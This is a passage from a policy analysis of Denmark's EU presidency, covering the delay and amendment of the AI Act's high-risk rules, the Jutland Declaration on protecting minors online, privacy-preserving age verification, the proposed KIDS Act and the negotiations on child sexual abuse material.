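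The Commission's answer is right about most of the requirements but understates the effect of the delay. As the Commission told governments on 15 December, no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Other rights and duties connected with high-risk systems therefore have no practical effect either, including the right under Article 86 to an explanation of certain decisions made with such a system.

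The delay could also exempt some systems permanently. Under the Commission's proposal, a system already on the market when the duties begin would stay exempt until its design changed significantly, though systems meant for public authorities would have to comply by August 2030. The 2024 law already contained a similar exemption, but a later start lets more systems benefit from it.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical. In its October paper, Denmark had asked for such assessments before the EU changed existing rules, as well as before it introduced new ones.

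The final law both loosened and tightened the AI Act. Negotiators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not automatically face the high-risk duties if its failure would endanger no one. They also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

### Denmark's own warning

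During the 2026 negotiations, Denmark made a similar objection to a different part of the package in *Simplification Without Deregulation*, an informal paper it signed with Slovenia and Spain. The paper is undated, but the three governments asked the presidency to uphold the Council's mandate, so they wrote it after the Council's position of March 2026 and, most likely, before the deal of 7 May.

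The dispute was about the two parts of Annex I. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Most of the Act does not apply to products under the laws in Section B, which covers areas such as civil aviation, and the EU has to write the requirements into each sector's own rules. Some negotiators wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B. Another proposal would have treated the Act's requirements as met whenever a product law pursued "the same objectives".

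The three governments objected that such a move would remove several duties, including quality management, registration, incident reporting and monitoring after sale. They argued that two laws can both aim at safe products and still require very different things. The EU's machinery regulation, for example, does not specify how a manufacturer should manage the data used to develop an AI system.

The governments' most practical argument was that giving each sector its own AI requirements would force the standards work to start again, sector by sector, when the common standards for all sectors were already late. They proposed a single application and assessment under both the AI Act and the product laws, joint guidelines and standards that connect the two.

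This position is in some tension with the October paper, in which Denmark wanted to abolish or reduce registration and ease quality management for small firms. It now listed both among the protections at risk. The two papers are still compatible, because reducing a duty within a common law differs from exempting whole groups of products. Denmark was more willing to loosen the AI Act's requirements than to give up its common structure.

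The final law gave the three governments part of what they wanted by moving machinery to Section B. However, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the law, the Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, along with its provisions on quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. These required additions do not include registration.

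Medical devices, toys and lifts stayed in Section A, where a stricter test than "the same objectives" applies. The Commission can limit the AI Act's application to these products only where the product law has similar requirements specifically for AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release carried by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

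## Getting ministers to agree on child protection: the Jutland Declaration and age verification

Denmark wanted lighter duties and later deadlines for AI companies, but it also wanted a new requirement for social media companies to check their users' ages. In October 2025, 25 of the 27 EU governments supported this in the Jutland Declaration, though they did not agree on a minimum age for access. The Commission proposed 15 in September 2026, and ministers were still divided over the details two months later.

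### What EU law already required

Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Small firms are exempt. The article also bans advertising to minors based on profiling. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to children's rights and well-being, according to a 2026 Commission recommendation.

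In July 2025 the Commission explained Article 28 in more than 60 pages of guidelines. Its advice included making minors' accounts private by default and adjusting recommendation algorithms to show them less harmful content, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). The Commission also recommended age verification for pornography and gambling, and for social media where national law sets a minimum age. The guidelines are not binding, as the media law researcher Stephan Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*.

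Denmark thought this left a gap. The DSA sets no minimum age for social media and lists age verification only as one possible measure for the largest platforms. Under Article 28, platforms need not collect extra personal data to find out which users are minors. In 2026 it was still unclear whether age verification would be voluntary or mandatory, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*. The DSA also covers only online intermediaries, such as platforms. In a September 2025 paper for the Council of the EU, the Danish presidency questioned whether the rules protected minors well enough in video games and AI chatbots.

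In June 2025, before its presidency began, Denmark joined Cyprus, France, Greece, Slovenia and Spain in asking for an EU-wide digital majority age, the age from which a child may use social media without special permission. The six governments also wanted compulsory age verification built into devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Slovenia and Spain provide information on age verification*.

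The think tank interface sees weak enforcement, rather than the law, as the main problem. Later events partly support this view. In February 2026, the European Commission (2026) preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. In July it warned Meta about features such as infinite scrolling, according to Cook and Chan's *EU chief weighs age restrictions for children using social media* (2026). The Commission could therefore act against addictive design under the existing law, but it could not use that law to set a single EU-wide minimum age. Leersen and Van Hoboken (2026) consider the existing protection strong but think new legislation could make minimum ages easier to enforce.

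### What the declaration contains

In the Danish EU Presidency's *The Jutland Declaration* (2025), ministers committed more firmly to age verification than to an age limit. They wanted the EU to require "effective and privacy-preserving age verification" from social networks and other services that are especially risky for minors. On the limit, they wrote only that "assessments on a digital majority age could help" to show when children should get access.

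The ministers left open the more controversial question of who should be kept off platforms altogether, so a government could sign the declaration without supporting a ban. Age checks are useful even without a ban, because a platform can turn off risky features for users it knows to be minors.

The declaration also covers the design of digital services. Ministers wanted to address infinite scrolling, autoplay, "streaks" that reward daily use, and notifications that make users afraid of missing out. They called for better regulation of certain loot boxes, which are video game purchases with random contents, and of pay-to-win systems. They suggested that smartphones have free parental controls switched on by default, but did not want platforms to shift their responsibility to parents.

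The ministers wrote that Europe needed to simplify its legislation but that there was also "an exceptional need to protect our minors online". Even so, they agreed only to "explore" whether the DSA needed additions. As evidence of harm, they cited a World Health Organization study in which problematic social media use among adolescents rose from 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2022. The increase is concerning, but it does not show that an age limit would reduce such use.

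Much of this wording was already in the draft of 26 September. Stieffatre's *In its Jutland Declaration, Danish Presidency of EU Council* quotes the same phrases on age verification and on exploring further measures. MLex's *Age verification, ‘digital majority age’ are next in EU child-safety push* reports that the main changes in the final draft included closer EU-wide alignment on age verification and support for a possible digital majority age.

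### Who signed and who refused

The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *European ministers support Danish declaration on better protection of children online* (2025) announced the support of "27 European countries". The signatories were 25 of the EU's 27 member states, plus Norway and Iceland. Belgium and Estonia did not sign.

Belgium declined to sign the Jutland Declaration, although it had publicly said in September that it would. Its federal minister Vanessa Matz said she regretted the decision and blamed a veto by the region of Flanders, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium declines to sign EU declaration on online child protection*. The Flemish media minister, Cieltje Van Achter, called the proposed measures "disproportionate". She did not think people should need a general identification tool such as Itsme, a Belgian identity app, to use YouTube or Instagram.

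Estonia objected to the policy itself. Its justice and digital minister, Liisa-Ly Pakosta, argued that an information society has to include young people and preferred better digital education and enforcement of existing rules, according to heise online's *EU states favour social media ban for children, few dissenters*. One of those rules is in the GDPR, which lets each state choose an age between 13 and 16 from which children can consent to online services using their data. This rule limits what platforms may do with a child's data but does not require them to verify age reliably.

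Some governments that signed also had doubts. The Dutch minister, Eddie van Marum, called age verification "intrusive" and found it easier to justify for products that are proven to be harmful and have a legal age limit, such as alcohol or online gambling.

### The debate in Horsens

Denmark's account of the meeting describes broader agreement than the declaration does. In the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of discussions during the informal meeting of Telecommunications Ministers* (2025), the presidency reported that the "vast majority" of ministers wanted a legally binding minimum age for social media. Most preferred a single EU limit, which platforms would find easier to apply, but some wanted each member state to choose. The suggested ages ranged from 14 to 16.

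The Agence Europe report *EU27 agree on principle of protecting minors online but not on method* was more cautious than Denmark's account. It said ministers mentioned ages from 12 to 16, with no clear majority for any of them. The most critical governments raised freedom of expression, children's access to information and the responsibility of parents, and doubted that the EU had the legal power to impose a ban. The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since ministers can agree that there should be an age limit without agreeing on the age. But Denmark was summarising a debate on its own priority, so its claim of a "vast majority" calls for some caution.

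Danish digital minister Caroline Stage Olsen favoured an age limit of 15 and wanted binding legislation, because "guidelines can change from one day to the next". She was willing to give member states some flexibility on the age, even if that risked different rules across the EU.

Ministers also broadly agreed on stronger parental controls, and some proposed sanctions for platforms that did not comply. Several stressed that no age verification system should put personal data at risk.

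### How to prove an age without giving a name

The Commission has developed a blueprint for age verification apps that member states can adapt. Before the debate in Horsens, an official from the Danish Agency for Digital Government presented Denmark's solution, which is compatible with the blueprint. It lets users prove that they are over a certain age, such as 15 or 18, without sharing other personal information. It is also meant to work with the future EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for storing official identity data and documents.

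Suppose Freja, a 16-year-old in Denmark, wants to open an account on a video platform that is limited to people aged 15 and over. Under the blueprint's design, the process has four steps:

1. Freja identifies herself to an approved issuer, for example with MitID, Denmark's national electronic ID. The issuer checks her date of birth and creates a digital certificate that contains "over 15" but not her name or birthday. It adds a digital signature so that nobody can alter the certificate unnoticed.
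2. The app stores the certificate on Freja's phone.
3. When she signs up, the platform asks for proof that she is over 15. The app shows her the request, and she approves it.
4. The app sends the certificate to the platform, which checks the issuer's signature and lets her open the account. The platform does not need to contact the issuer about Freja.

The issuer knows who Freja is but not where she uses the certificate. The platform receives a valid proof of age that does not include her name or exact age. She may still give the platform her email address or phone number, so her account is not necessarily anonymous.

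If Freja uses the same certificate on several sites, the sites could compare certificates and work out that the same person visited all of them. To prevent this, the blueprint provides for batches of single-use certificates. An issuer that kept copies could still identify Freja if a platform shared her certificate with it. A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this by letting the app prove mathematically that it holds a valid certificate without showing it.

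### Where age checks fail

None of this guarantees that the person holding the phone is the one who obtained the certificate. A 12-year-old could use a parent's or older sibling's device. A PIN or fingerprint check makes that harder, but it does not help if the older person agrees to unlock the app. A face scan at every login would be stricter but would take away much of the privacy that the system is meant to protect.

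Children can also avoid the check entirely, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in a country without the rule. Australia has banned under-16s from social media accounts since December 2025. In August 2026 its online safety regulator found that teenagers were getting around the ban fairly easily, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Australian platforms can choose among several methods, including estimating age from a face, so the finding does not directly test the European app. But a more secure certificate would not stop a child from borrowing an adult's account or using a VPN.

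Supporters can reply that a law may reduce use without ending it, as with age limits for alcohol. That is reasonable, but the benefit then depends on how many children stay off the platforms, which the number of closed accounts does not measure.

The blueprint allows people without an electronic ID to obtain a certificate in other ways, such as with a passport or identity card, and the Commission's app works on any device, according to JD Supra's *European Commission announces digital age verification app*. But a 15-year-old is less likely than an adult to have a suitable document, so an "over 15" check may exclude some people who are old enough.

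Van Achter's objection also remains partly valid. The app does not reveal users' identities to platforms, but it could still make official proof of age a normal requirement for using online services, including for adults. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that age verification was "not a silver bullet" and raised serious privacy concerns.

The apps were still being introduced in late 2026. The Commission had asked for at least one compliant solution in every member state by 31 December, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The Commission's own open-source version, announced in April, was also due by the end of the year.

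### From the declaration to the KIDS Act

Support for a minimum age grew after Horsens. In November 2025 Parliament called for an EU-wide limit of 16, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. In March 2026 national leaders agreed that a digital minimum age was important but said national powers must be respected, according to The Star's *Europe's leaders urge minimum age on social media platforms* (2026). Digital ministers again asked for flexibility on the age at an informal meeting in Nicosia in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries back European approach to protecting minors but want flexibility*.

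The ministers in Horsens also backed an expert panel that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already announced. They expected its advice by the end of 2025, but the panel did not report until 13 July 2026. It recommended restricting access for children under 13 until companies could show that their services were safe by design. Schaefer (2026) notes in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* that the age limit was only one part of the 156-page report.

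On 17 September the Commission went further and proposed an age limit of 15. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* justifies a single age as a way to replace diverging national rules and give all children in the EU similar protection. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state.

Under the proposal, children under 15 could not open their own accounts on social networks or video-sharing platforms with risky features, such as recommendations based on profiling. Dreyer observes that every large platform currently has at least one such feature, so the age limit would apply almost everywhere. Parents could open restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, limited to one hour a day. The age limit would not cover messaging services or watching videos without an account.

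Platforms would have six months to check the ages of existing users and would then have to deactivate the accounts of those whose age they could not establish. They could skip the check if they were already highly certain that a user was old enough, for example because of the account's age or a stored credit card. This would spare many adults from using an age verification app, but someone with a newer account and no suitable ID could lose access.

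The accounts opened by parents create another privacy problem. A certificate that someone is over 15 need not identify anyone, but proof of parental responsibility has to link a particular adult to a particular child. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, warned that such data would attract cybercriminals. The group represents companies that the law would regulate, but some governments also had serious concerns about how parents would prove custody.

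Much of the proposal concerns design rather than age. It would restrict infinite scrolling, reward tricks, night-time notifications and unsolicited contact from strangers. These duties would also cover online games and AI chatbots, which Denmark had asked about in September 2025. By focusing on design, the Commission is also responding to doubts about the EU's legal powers. Dreyer explains that judging media content has traditionally been a national matter, whereas common design rules for digital services can be based on the EU's power to regulate its internal market.

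A second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, is meant to tackle addictive design and other practices that are unfair to consumers. In September 2026, the Commission was expected to present it by the end of the year, according to *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s* (Scott, 2026). Scott estimated that the KIDS Act could apply from 2028 at the earliest.

### Denmark's own limit of 15

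Denmark pursued its own age limit without waiting for the EU. On 7 November 2025, during its presidency, the government reached an agreement with other parties that included a national minimum age for certain social media, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Country profile 2026* (2026). Macau Daily Times' *Copenhagen plans to severely restrict social media use for young people* reports that the limit was to be 15, though some parents could allow access from 13, and that the government hoped for a law as early as mid-2026.

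By November 2026 Denmark was taking a stricter line in the Council. Education, youth, culture and sport ministers discussed the KIDS Act on 20 November (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Calls For Coherent Regulatory Framework as Part of EU Kids Act*, 2026). Denmark and Poland wanted an age limit of 15 without exceptions, according to *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Austria feared that letting parents open accounts would shift responsibility from platforms to parents, and the Netherlands pointed out that not every child gets the same parental support. Germany and Italy liked the gradual approach.

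Most governments supported some minimum age. Estonia still opposed one, and its culture minister, Heidy Purga, argued that children would get around a ban and that it could give adults a false sense of security. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Hungary, Lithuania, Malta and Portugal did not say whether they supported a limit. All six had signed the Jutland Declaration, which did not require signatories to take a position on one.

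Denmark also wanted to be able to apply its own age limit until the EU law took effect. But the Commission was delaying national laws by twelve months to avoid conflicts with the KIDS Act, and had already delayed Austria's until July 2027. The EU legislation Denmark had asked for could therefore delay its national limit.

National limits also face constitutional challenges. In August 2026 France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban for under-15s. According to Inside Privacy, the Council found that the ban disproportionately restricted freedom of expression and that the legislature had not provided enough privacy safeguards for the necessary age checks. The ruling does not bind the EU, but courts could raise the same questions about an EU limit.

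### The separate law on child sexual abuse material

Under Denmark's presidency, the Council also agreed its position on a long-disputed regulation against child sexual abuse material, despite opposition from the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Poland. The position would not force messaging services to scan private messages, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *Chat Control is in the final stretch*. It would still allow voluntary scanning, which critics quoted in an article on Youboox, a digital newsstand, called error-prone mass surveillance. The article cites German police data showing that half of all reports had no criminal relevance. Negotiations with Parliament were due to begin on 9 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 13767* (2025). Cyprus planned the final round for 29 June 2026, but EDRi reported that the talks were already facing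 delays.
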